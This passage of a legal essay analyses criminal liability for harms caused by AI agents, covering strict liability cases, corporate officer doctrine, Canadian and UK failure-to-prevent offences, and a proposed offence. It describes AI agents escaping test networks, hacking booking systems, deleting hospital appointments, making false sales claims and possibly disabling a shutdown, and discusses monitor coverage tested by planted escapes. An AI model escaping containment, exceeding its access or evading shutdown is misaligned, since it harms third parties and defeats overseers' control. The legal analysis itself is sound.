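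The leading early federal case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Balint et al* (1922). Prosecutors accused the defendants of selling derivatives of opium and coca leaves without the official order form. The defendants objected that prosecutors hadn't alleged in the indictment that they knew what the drugs were. Chief Justice Taft held that prosecutors didn't need to, because Congress had preferred punishing an innocent seller to exposing innocent buyers to the drugs. He thought Congress had probably also considered that sellers can find out what they are selling, and that their knowledge is hard to prove. Both points also apply to developers of software agents, who hold their agents' logs.

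In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court described what these offences have in common. Most punish neglect, and many violations create a danger without injuring anyone. The accused could usually have prevented the violation with reasonable care. Penalties are commonly small, and a conviction does little damage to the offender's reputation. The case itself concerned a scrap collector accused of stealing bomb casings. The Court considered theft a different kind of crime, so it refused to drop the requirement of intent merely because Congress hadn't mentioned it.

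The penalty mattered again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994). Harold Staples had an unregistered rifle with military parts that let it fire automatically. He said it had never done so while he owned it. The offence carried up to ten years in prison, and the statute specified no state of mind. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically. Owning an ordinary gun is lawful and common, so it doesn't give the owner reason to expect strict regulation, and the heavy penalty suggested that Congress had not meant to punish owners who didn't know what their guns could do.

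The Court contrasted gun owners with people who sell narcotics or keep hand grenades, who know that they are dealing with something dangerous. Even a public welfare offence generally requires that knowledge. Someone who ships acid believing it is distilled water would not be guilty of breaking the rules on shipping acid.

Most people who use an agent resemble the gun owner, because sending software to book a fitness class is lawful and doesn't seem dangerous. A developer that switches off a model's safeguards to measure how well it hacks is closer to the owner of the grenades. If Congress passed a law on agents that named no state of mind, judges would be more likely to read it as imposing strict liability if it covered only such tests and carried a small penalty. A heavy penalty wouldn't rule out strict liability, though, since the statute in *Balint* allowed up to five years in prison.

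### Dotterweich, Park and the rats

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this kind of guilt to company officers. The Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs, repacked them under its own label and shipped them. Shipping adulterated or misbranded drugs was a misdemeanour under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, whether or not anyone knew what was wrong with them. The jury couldn't reach a verdict on the company but convicted its president.

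Five of the nine justices upheld his conviction. They reasoned that companies act only through people and that if only companies were guilty, a fine might become what a congressional committee had called a "license fee" for an illegitimate business. They therefore held that anyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment was guilty. The majority declined to say which employees this covered and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to decide. Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that nobody had shown that the president knew about the drugs.

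John Park's case shows how far this reaches in a large company. Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors found rat and mouse droppings in the Baltimore warehouse, and a bale of Jello with a hole chewed by a rodent. The agency wrote to Park again in January 1972. He consulted Acme's head of legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with it. In March the inspectors found the warehouse cleaner but still infested.

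Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and was convicted and fined $50 on each of five counts. An appeals court reversed his conviction because the jury might have thought it could convict him without finding any "wrongful action".

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the responsible corporate officer doctrine and reinstated, by six votes to three, the conviction of John Park, a supermarket chain's president, over food stored in a rat-infested warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. They didn't have to show that he knew about the rats.

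An officer can argue in his defence that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. He has to produce some evidence of this, but prosecutors must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. Park said that he had delegated sanitation to dependable people. The Court considered the 1970 letter good evidence against this defence. Largely the same people were responsible for both warehouses, so the letter had already given him reason to doubt his system. The Court added that even if nobody could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, a president could still see to basic hygiene in 16 warehouses.

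Justice Stewart, dissenting, agreed with much of this and called it "the language of negligence". He objected that the trial judge had told the jury to convict Park if he had a "responsible relation" to the situation, without saying what that meant. Stewart paraphrased the instruction as "You must find the defendant guilty if you conclude that he is guilty." So the justices left some doubt about whether an officer must have been careless to be convicted.

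### Jail over contaminated eggs

The doubt matters more when the penalty is prison, as in the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016). Austin "Jack" DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006, tests of the barns and hens found salmonella increasingly often. The company hired consultants, but it tested the eggs only once before July 2010. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill that year. FDA inspectors found rodents and frogs in the laying areas, and manure piled so high that it had pushed a screen out of a door.

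The company pleaded guilty to bribing an inspector and selling eggs with false dates, both felonies, and to a misdemeanour for shipping contaminated eggs. The father and son, as responsible officers, pleaded guilty only to the misdemeanour. The government accepted that it had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. JD Supra reports that the sentences also included a year of supervised release.

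The DeCosters appealed, arguing that the Constitution did not allow prison for an offence that they hadn't known about. They lost by two votes to one, but the three judges gave three different accounts of their fault:

| Judge | Were the DeCosters at fault? | Must an officer be at fault to go to prison? |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy | Yes, they negligently failed to prevent the outbreak | A guilty mind is not part of the offence, and three months is a short sentence |
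| Gruender | Yes, they were negligent | Yes, *Park* requires negligence |
| Beam (dissenting) | No, their conduct was "almost wholly nonculpable" | Yes, and negligence is not enough here |

The case is therefore not authority for jailing a careful executive. Both judges in the majority relied on negligence, and Gruender thought that prison for a subordinate's violation alone would raise serious constitutional doubts. Beam's best point was that no regulation had required the company to test its eggs before July 2010. That is some evidence of what counted as normal care, but the DeCosters' own barns had tested positive for salmonella for years, and they had got rid of it at their farms in Maine.

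More troublingly, no jury decided whether the DeCosters had been negligent, because they had agreed that the sentencing judge could find facts on the balance of probabilities. Executives who plead guilty to a minor strict liability offence could therefore go to prison because of negligence that prosecutors never had to prove beyond reasonable doubt.

### An executive in charge of agents

Suppose a statute made it a misdemeanour to test an agent's hacking ability on a network with an open internet connection. A supplier leaves one open, and nobody at the developer notices. The executive in charge of testing has never seen the network but can order checks on it and halt the tests. Under *Park*, that power is enough for a conviction, at least if the executive could have discovered the connection with proper care.

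The executive could not watch 50,000 runs, just as Park could not inspect 874 shops. But those runs might share a few dozen test environments, and making sure that someone checks each environment is much more like keeping 16 warehouses clean. An earlier escape in another department would serve as a warning, as the Philadelphia letter did for Park, especially if the same team had set up both networks.

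The defence of powerlessness would help an executive who had asked to stop the tests but was overruled by the chief executive, who is then the better defendant. It might also help if an agent got out through a flaw that nobody could have found, since the Court said the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act doesn't demand what is "objectively impossible". It would be a poor argument for an executive who had let the supplier control the network without keeping any right to inspect it.

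None of this applies without an underlying offence, and the main AI statutes don't create one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but its penalties, like those in New York's RAISE Act, are civil. The federal FRONTIER Act, Hawley-Murphy bill and GUARD Act are still proposals, and the last two require negligence or more. The CFAA requires intent to access a computer. Slabe concluded in August 2026 that no criminal offence squarely fitted that summer's intrusions, and cited Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who suggest that the new state laws may not even have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

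Older statutes already apply to some uses of agents. If an agent running a food warehouse switched off the refrigeration to save electricity and the food rotted, the executive responsible for the warehouse could be in Park's position. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also covers medical devices, which include some diagnostic software. An executive could therefore face a misdemeanour charge for shipping a misbranded AI product without knowing what was wrong with it.

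Strict liability suits specific duties. A chapter in Gless and Whalen-Bridge argues that general prohibitions on causing harm give too little guidance to people who build robots, and that rules written for making, programming and using robots would be better. Slabe would accept strict liability for a developer that misses a reporting deadline or releases a model without a required audit. A manager can know whether the company has done either of those things, but not whether an agent will ever hurt anyone.

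### Damages and punishment

Strict liability is much less controversial in tort, the part of civil law that compensates victims. A person who keeps a tiger pays for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. This makes sense even if the owner is not considered a wrongdoer, because the owner, not the victim, chose to create the risk. According to Slabe, Gabriel Weil would treat frontier AI development the same way, so that a developer pays for the harm its agents do even if it took every precaution.

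A criminal fine goes to the state, and a conviction condemns the defendant. A criminal court can also place a company on probation and order it to run a supervised safety programme. An award of damages does none of these things, and it depends on someone suing. Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not sue. That was sensible for a smaller company that depends on the big developers, but a prosecutor doesn't share that commercial interest.

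### A model of care and activity

Supporters of strict liability argue that it makes companies more careful, which is true only under certain conditions. Take a company whose agents might break into other computers, at an average cost to the victim of $200,000. It can leave its test network as it is, seal it, or seal it and have a person watch as well:

| Precautions | Cost per run | Chance of an intrusion | Expected harm per run | Cost plus harm |
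|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1 in 10,000 | $20 | $20 |
| Sealed network | $6 | 1 in 50,000 | $4 | $10 |
| Sealed network and a person watching | $12 | 1 in 200,000 | $1 | $13 |

Sealing the network is the best choice for society. Watching as well costs another $6 and prevents only $3 of harm.

Let *c* be the cost of precautions per run, *p* the chance of an intrusion, *H* the harm, *q* the chance that an intrusion leads to a conviction, and *F* the fine. The expected cost per run is *c* + *pH* for society and, under strict liability, *c* + *pqF* for the company. These are equal when *F* = *H*/*q*. If the harm is $200,000 and one intrusion in four leads to a conviction, the right fine is $800,000. The company then seals its network, because that costs it $10 per run and the alternatives cost $20 or $13.

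Now suppose that the company is guilty only if it was negligent, and that courts regard a sealed network as reasonable care. The company still expects to pay $20 a run without a sealed network, but only the $6 with one, because it can no longer be guilty. It therefore seals the network under this rule too, so the two rules produce the same care.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how many runs the company makes. Suppose 30,000 runs are worth $25 each to the company and another 20,000 are worth $8 each. Under the negligence rule each run costs the company $6, so it makes all 50,000. Under strict liability each costs $10, so it drops the 20,000 less valuable ones. Society gains because those runs would have earned the company $40,000 after precautions and caused an expected $80,000 of harm to others. The economist Steven Shavell made this argument about accident law in 1980.

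The result reverses if outsiders benefit from the runs. If each of the cheaper runs also produced safety findings worth $5 to other developers, it would be worth $13 in total and cost society $10. Strict liability would still stop it, because the company would pay for the harm and receive nothing for the findings.

The size of the fine also matters. If the fine is $200,000, the company that takes no precautions expects to pay $5 a run, which is less than the $6 it costs to seal the network. Under either rule, it would leave the network open and treat convictions as a business expense, the "license fee" that worried Congress. If the fine is above $1.6 million, strict liability would lead the company to pay for the wasteful watcher, but the negligence rule would not, provided that courts set the standard correctly.

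Holding executives personally liable is one way to address fines that are too low, since a company can't serve an executive's prison sentence. It can also make executives too cautious, because they bear the whole risk of prison but receive only part of the profit from the agents.

### Convicting the careful

In a footnote to *Morissette*, the Court quoted the scholar Francis Sayre's warning that substantial punishment of the morally innocent would "so outrage the feelings of the community as to nullify its own enforcement". Slabe makes a similar objection for AI, arguing that a conviction expresses less condemnation if a company can be guilty even when it can prove that it did everything right.

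In the model, a company with a sealed network has about a 22 per cent chance of at least one strict-liability conviction over 50,000 independent runs, compared with about 71 per cent for a company with no precautions. If nine companies in ten seal their networks and the rest take no precautions, nearly three-quarters of the convicted companies will be careful ones. As more companies take precautions, a conviction becomes weaker evidence that a particular company was careless.

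Slabe also fears that strict criminal liability would deter useful work. He argues that transporting nuclear waste serves one purpose, so society loses little if the law discourages some of it, whereas AI has a very wide range of beneficial uses. This is a good reason not to impose strict liability for every harm, but a weak reason not to impose it for breaches of reporting or audit rules, which a company can obey without giving up any useful project. In the Gless and Whalen-Bridge volume, Thomas Weigend would hold a company guilty for what its robots do only if people acting for it were at least negligent.

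Companies can't go to prison, so holding them strictly liable doesn't raise the worry about jailing people who did nothing wrong. But this doesn't support the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which individuals can be imprisoned.

The better reply is that negligence is hard to prove, because the logs and the engineers are inside the company. Suppose that having to prove it cuts the chance of conviction from 25 per cent to 5 per cent. With the fine still at $800,000, a company with an open network would then expect to pay only $4 a run, so it would not spend $6 on sealing the network. Strict liability would restore its incentive to take care. But making the company prove that it was careful would also solve this problem, and would spare the companies that can prove it.

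### Canada's middle category

Canadian courts have done this for regulatory offences since the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). The city had hired a company to dispose of its refuse, and the company used a site beside Cannon Creek, which became polluted. Prosecutors charged the city itself with causing or permitting the pollution. Justice Dickson, writing for a unanimous court, rejected the choice between proving a guilty mind and convicting without any fault. He recognised three categories of offence:

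| Canadian name | What the prosecutor proves | Can reasonable care be a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Mens rea offence | The prohibited act and a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness | The prosecutor must prove the state of mind in any case |
| Strict liability | The prohibited act | Yes, if the defendant proves it on the balance of probabilities |
| Absolute liability | The prohibited act | No |

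The names can mislead American readers, because Canada uses "absolute liability" for what they would call strict liability without a defence. *Absolute Liability Offences* explains that Canadian courts presume a regulatory offence belongs in the middle category unless the legislature has clearly said that the act alone is enough to convict. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada held that combining absolute liability with possible imprisonment violates Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Under that principle, an executive like Jack DeCoster could go to prison only if the law had given him a chance to show that he took reasonable care.

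In the model, this defence lets a careful company escape conviction but still gives a careless one a reason to take care, because prosecutors no longer have to find evidence of carelessness. It doesn't discourage the 20,000 less valuable runs, since a company that can prove its care pays only for its precautions. Strict liability in tort could discourage them, and the damages would go to the victims.

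The defence is demanding. Dickson asked whether the defendant had set up a proper system to prevent the offence and had taken reasonable steps to make sure it worked. Hiring a contractor did not by itself excuse the city, and he ordered a new trial on whether it had been careful. Anthropic would face a similar inquiry if an offence of this type had covered its tests. A closed network was a proper system, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular had made sure the network was actually closed.

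## Offences of failing to prevent harm, and fault located in the organisation

Canada's defence of reasonable care shifts the focus of a trial from what a company knew to how it was run. The UK has done something similar for bribery, tax evasion and fraud. If somebody working for a company commits one of these crimes, the company is guilty of a separate failure-to-prevent offence unless it proves that it had good enough procedures to prevent the crime. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone senior knew about it.

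### Bribery, then fraud

The failure-to-prevent model began with section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010*. A prosecutor must show that a person "associated with" the company bribed someone, intending to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the company. An associated person is anyone who performs services for or on behalf of the company, and the Act presumes that employees do. The company has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" against bribery.

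Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* applies the same structure to fraud. It covers only large organisations, meaning those that meet two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The associated person can be an employee, an agent, a subsidiary or anyone else performing services for or on behalf of the organisation. That person must commit a listed offence, such as false accounting or fraud by false representation. They must also intend to benefit the organisation, directly or indirectly, or a client they serve on its behalf.

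The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), explains that prosecutors can pursue the company without charging the fraudster, but they must then prove the fraud beyond reasonable doubt at the company's trial. The company need not actually benefit, and benefiting it need not be the fraudster's main motive. For example, a salesperson who lies to customers may care only about commission, but the commission depends on the company making the sale, so the salesperson still counts as intending to benefit the company.

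The company then has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances, or that it was reasonable to have none. According to the Home Office, a company that hasn't assessed the risk will rarely succeed, and one that strictly follows the guidance may still fail if it has ignored a danger specific to its own business. The penalty on conviction is a fine.

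Few juries have considered what good procedures look like. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about thirty staff, which had argued that a business its size didn't need elaborate controls against bribery. Most bribery cases end in settlements. In 2026 Ultra Electronics agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs. The New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) called the settlement the first deferred prosecution agreement in five years. The tax evasion offence dates from 2017, but the first company charged with it, Bennett Verby, appeared in court only in August 2025, and Mayer Brown (2025) gives a provisional trial date of September 2027. The fraud offence took effect on 1 September 2025. Nearly a year later there were no reported prosecutions or settlements under it, according to Trowers & Hamlins'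 *Early lessons from Ultra Electronics*.

### Why an AI agent does not fit section 199

Suppose a large insurer sells policies online through a software agent with a sales target, and the agent tells thousands of customers that a policy covers flood damage when it doesn't.

| What section 199 requires | If a salesperson did it | If the software agent did it |
|---|---|---|
| A person associated with the insurer | An employee qualifies | The agent does a salesperson's job but is not a person |
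| A listed fraud offence | The salesperson lied dishonestly, knowing the statement was or might be untrue | The statement was false, but software can't commit an offence |
| An intention to benefit the insurer | The commission depended on the sale | The agent may have pursued sales, but the Act requires a person's intention |

In UK statutes, "person" normally includes companies and other bodies as well as human beings, but software is none of these. The insurer is therefore not guilty under section 199, even if it had no procedures, because the defence matters only once prosecutors have proved the elements of the offence.

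The section can still apply if a human acts dishonestly. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) describes a finance director who approves an AI-written announcement that a project has become a profitable contract. The director knows that nobody has signed the contract yet, and assumes that any complaint can be blamed on the AI. This is ordinary fraud, even though an AI drafted the announcement. Saved prompts could even help prosecutors by showing that the director had asked for optimistic wording.

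The case is more doubtful when an employee knows that AI tools invent facts but approves a draft without checking it. Knowing that a statement "might be" untrue meets the knowledge requirement for fraud by false representation, but the employee must also have been dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people, and laziness isn't dishonesty. Someone who noticed a suspicious figure and let it through because it would raise the share price would be much closer to dishonesty.

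Outside suppliers complicate this a little because a supplier is a person in law. The Home Office distinguishes services performed on a company's behalf from services provided to it. A firm that runs the insurer's sales desk is probably an associated person, but one that only rents it a model probably isn't. In either case, somebody at the supplier would still have to commit fraud.

Ministers can add to the Act's list only offences of dishonesty, offences similar to those already there, and certain money laundering offences. Hacking doesn't fit easily, so it would probably need a new statute. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), an options paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, suggested that the government consider an offence of failing to prevent computer misuse. The Commission thought that employees might well hack for their employer's advantage,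 and that it was reasonable to expect technical restrictions. But this offence too would require a person to have hacked to benefit the company, and nobody did so in the Hugging Face intrusion. An offence covering agents would have to apply without a human hacker or an intended benefit.

### Finding fault in the organisation

Australia has gone further in looking for fault in the company itself. Since 1995 its federal Criminal Code has let prosecutors prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness through its "corporate culture", defined as an "attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" within the company or the relevant part of it. Prosecutors must show either that the culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance.

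In principle, this could supply the intent missing from a hacking charge over an escaped agent. In Australia, contributing substantially to unauthorised access counts as causing it, so an engineer who started the run might have carried out the conduct the offence requires. If messages showed that the team regularly restarted agents after break-ins, and that managers praised the team for staying on schedule, a prosecutor could argue that the company's culture tolerated unauthorised access. The company would reply that its culture tolerated haste, but not unauthorised access.

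The provisions have had almost no effect in practice. The Law Commission cites a 2020 finding by its Australian counterpart that only one case had considered them. In that case, the judge ordered the acquittal of a fishing company on a charge that required dishonesty, which the provisions don't cover. The Australian commission also thought it conceptually difficult to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company had failed to create a culture that never existed.

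Organisational fault is easier to define for negligence. Section 22.1 of Canada's Criminal Code requires that one of the organisation's representatives committed an offence of negligence, or that several did things that would have been an offence if one person had done them all. The senior officer responsible for the relevant activity, or the senior officers together, must also have departed markedly from the care expected to prevent the offence. Prosecutors have won cases under this rule. Metron Construction pleaded guilty to criminal negligence after a platform hanging from a Toronto high-rise collapsed in 2009, killing four men. An appeal court raised its fine from $200,000 to $750,000.

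It makes more sense to add together different people's carelessness than their knowledge. The Law Commission points out that a company may be negligent because nobody in it had the necessary responsibility. Uber's braking limits, one-person crews and unwatched recordings were the work of different groups, and jurors applying the Canadian rule could have considered all three together.

The UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 doesn't require an individual offender. According to Lexis+'s summary, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and grossly breaches a duty of care, and the failure is substantially attributable to senior management. If a hospital let an agent adjust drug doses with nobody checking, and a patient died, it would not matter that software chose the dose. Of the existing offences discussed here, this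 one fits agents best, but it applies only when somebody has died.

It is also rarely used. The workplace safety magazine Hazards reports that the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed its files in June 2024 and listed 43 concluded cases since 2011, or about three a year. Campaigners had projected around 45 a year, and a lower forecast, cited by Lexis+, was 10 to 12. An older count by the law firm Kingsley Napley found fewer than 30 convictions since 2008. Union research reported by the safety charity RoSPA found no recorded prosecutions in Scotland. A similar offence covers care providers whose staff ill-treat patients. By 2022 the Law Commission knew of no prosecution for it, and suspected that having to prove a gross breach was part of the reason.

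### TD Bank's monitoring programme

The closest American parallel is the banking offence mentioned earlier of wilfully failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the bank laundered money or wanted anyone else to.

TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to commit this offence, among others, and agreed to pay about $1.8 billion to the Justice Department. According to the department, the bank's automated monitoring missed about 92 per cent of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, over more than six years. Executives held down compliance spending while the bank grew. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

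The monitoring software missed the transactions because people had decided what it would watch. A developer that told its monitors to read only a small share of its agents' transcripts would have made a similar decision. But Congress has never required developers to have such a programme, and even if it did so on the banking model, prosecutors would have to prove that the failure was wilful. An honest belief that the monitoring was good enough would probably defeat the charge.

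### How prosecutors judge a compliance programme

Under the US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company and what settlement to offer should ask whether its compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice.

A revision in September 2024 added questions about AI. Prosecutors should ask how the company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey the criminal law, what controls keep the technology to its intended purposes, and what standard of human decision-making the company measures it against. They should also compare the technology the company uses to find business with the technology it uses to detect risks. When a developer tests an agent's hacking ability, breaking into systems is the intended purpose, so the important controls are the ones that limit where the agent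 can do it.

British prosecutors use a similar list. Travers Smith's *The Compliance Conundrum* lists six headings: proportionate procedures, top-level commitment, risk assessment, due diligence, communication, and monitoring and review. For statements written by AI, WilmerHale expects investigators to ask who approved them, what training those people had and what checks the company required before release. Good answers can acquit a British company of failing to prevent fraud, but in America they can at most influence the prosecutor or reduce the sentence. The Crown Prosecution Service cited this difference as a reason not to adopt the American rule, which it thought might weaken companies' incentive to develop compliance programmes.

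### Slabe's proposed offence

Slabe, who as a policy adviser in Australia led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences, wants to adapt section 199 so that the offence needs no human offender. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the company developed and deployed the system. They would not have to prove that anyone had a guilty state of mind. Deployment would include internal use, so the unreleased model in the Hugging Face intrusion would count as deployed. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe describes this as in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed.

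Slabe prefers this to Diamantis's proposal to treat the agent as an employee, partly because the verdict would depend on the company's precautions. Slabe also sees an advantage for prosecutors, who would only have to prove harm and its connection to the company's system, without fitting the agent's behaviour to the definition of a crime.

That last advantage has a drawback, because section 199's requirement of an underlying fraud also excludes lawful harm. A purchasing agent that switches to a cheaper supplier might cost the old one $10 million, and an agent that truthfully reports a dangerous flaw in a product might bankrupt the manufacturer. Raising the threshold wouldn't exclude either case, because the losses are large. A better approach would be to list the kinds of harm the statute covers, such as unauthorised access, destruction of data and physical injury.

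A failure-to-prevent offence would also have to specify whether it covers helping someone cause harm. Slabe's first element refers to harm that the system "caused", but the precautions in the defence extend to "materially assisting or encouraging" harm. If assistance is enough, Florida's prosecutors could charge OpenAI over the university shooting without proving that anyone at the company intended to help the shooter. The trial would then be mainly about how ChatGPT handles conversations about guns and crowds.

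### An intrusion on trial

In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing an agent on a rented network. A contractor has opened an outside connection for maintenance and forgotten to close it. The agent gets out through this connection, enters a hospital group's booking system and deletes 40,000 appointments. Repairs cost $2 million, which is above the statutory threshold of $500,000.

| Issue | Evidence for the prosecution | Evidence for the developer |
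|---|---|---|
| Harm | Repair bills, overtime records and cancelled appointments | The hospital's lack of backups, which added to the cost |
| Link to the agent | The agent's transcript and network records, which match the deletions minute by minute | Any sign of another intruder that night |
| Development and deployment | Training records and the log showing that staff started the run | Little, since internal tests count |
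| Keeping the agent in | News of earlier escapes at other companies; a contractual right to inspect the network, used only once | A clean scan six weeks earlier; the contractor's failure to report the change |
| Stopping the agent | An alert at 9.10 pm that nobody read until 8 am; an engineer's request for an $80,000 automatic shutdown, which a manager postponed | Drills in which staff answered alerts within 20 minutes; a plan to install the shutdown by the end of the year |

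The first three issues would probably take up little of the trial. On the fourth, the scan makes the open connection look partly like bad luck. The developer would find the fifth much harder to explain, because it knew about a fairly cheap device that might have stopped the agent and had put off buying it. A jury could easily convict. The same evidence would not show that anyone intended the intrusion, and it might not show recklessness either, since the manager may have believed the network was sealed.

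If the developer had installed the shutdown and the agent had disabled it through a flaw nobody knew about, acquittal would be much more likely.

### The reversed burden

Jurors who think there is a 40 per cent chance that the developer's precautions were reasonable must convict under Slabe's offence, but they would have to acquit if prosecutors had to prove carelessness beyond reasonable doubt.

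The Law Commission defended the reversed burden in failure-to-prevent offences on several grounds: prosecutors must first prove the underlying crime, the company knows far more about its own procedures than they do, nobody goes to prison, and a conviction implies less blame than one for the underlying crime. Most of these grounds apply to developers too. The first is weaker, because under Slabe's proposal prosecutors would have to prove harm, but not a crime, before the burden shifted. This is another reason for a statute to list the harms it covers.

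The US Constitution would probably allow the offence. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, because the state had made this a defence rather than an element of the crime. Congress could likewise make reasonable precautions a defence that the defendant must prove.

### Paper compliance and missing standards

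Companies may respond to such an offence by producing compliance documents that do little to prevent harm. Having a compliance programme did not stop TD Bank from breaking the law. GC100, a group representing senior lawyers at large British companies, told the Law Commission that an offence of failing to prevent fraud would lead companies to reassess their controls, which would "add cost but little value".

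A court can ask an agent's developer for test results as well as a policy. The developer can plant fake escapes in its test runs and count how many its monitors catch. If they catch all of 60 planted escapes, the rule of thumb used earlier for clean runs puts the miss rate below about 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That figure covers only escapes like the planted ones, and an agent may find a route that nobody thought to plant. Even so, such tests are much better evidence than a signed statement that the company takes containment seriously.

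It is harder to say how good the results have to be. The 2023 Act requires the government to publish guidance on preventing fraud, and companies had that guidance ten months before the offence took effect. Slabe's outline does not require the government to publish guidance, and developers have no settled standard for containing agents. Comparing a defendant with its competitors would help only if most of them were careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a civil case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm, the tugs' owners argued that few tug companies supplied radios. The court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be less careful than it should be.

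Without official guidance, juries would set the standard case by case, after an accident and already knowing the outcome. The guidance would go out of date quickly, so the government would have to revise it often, and following it shouldn't guarantee an acquittal.

### When a customer runs the agent

Slabe's offence applies to a company that both developed and deployed the system. A developer that sells access to its agent has done both, so it could be guilty because of what the agent does for a customer. The offence works well in the case of the man who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. He gave an ordinary instruction, and the developer was better placed than he was to stop the agent from hacking the booking system.

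A failure-to-prevent offence that only developers can commit works badly when the customer is a business that gives the agent administrator passwords, turns off the approval step and ignores two warnings. That business controls the precautions that matter most, but it can't commit the offence because it didn't develop the agent. It is also unclear who the developer is when one company trains a model and another builds a product on it.

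Under the Home Office's guidance on subcontractors, what a company can reasonably be expected to do depends on how much it controls and supervises those who act for it. Responsibility for a software agent could be divided on the same basis. The developer would answer for training the model and monitoring the use it hosts, and the business customer would answer for passwords and permissions.

Extending the offence to operators would require an exception for private individuals. Section 199's size limits would provide one, but they would also exempt a start-up with 60 employees and £20 million in turnover, even if its agent could break into a hospital's computer systems.
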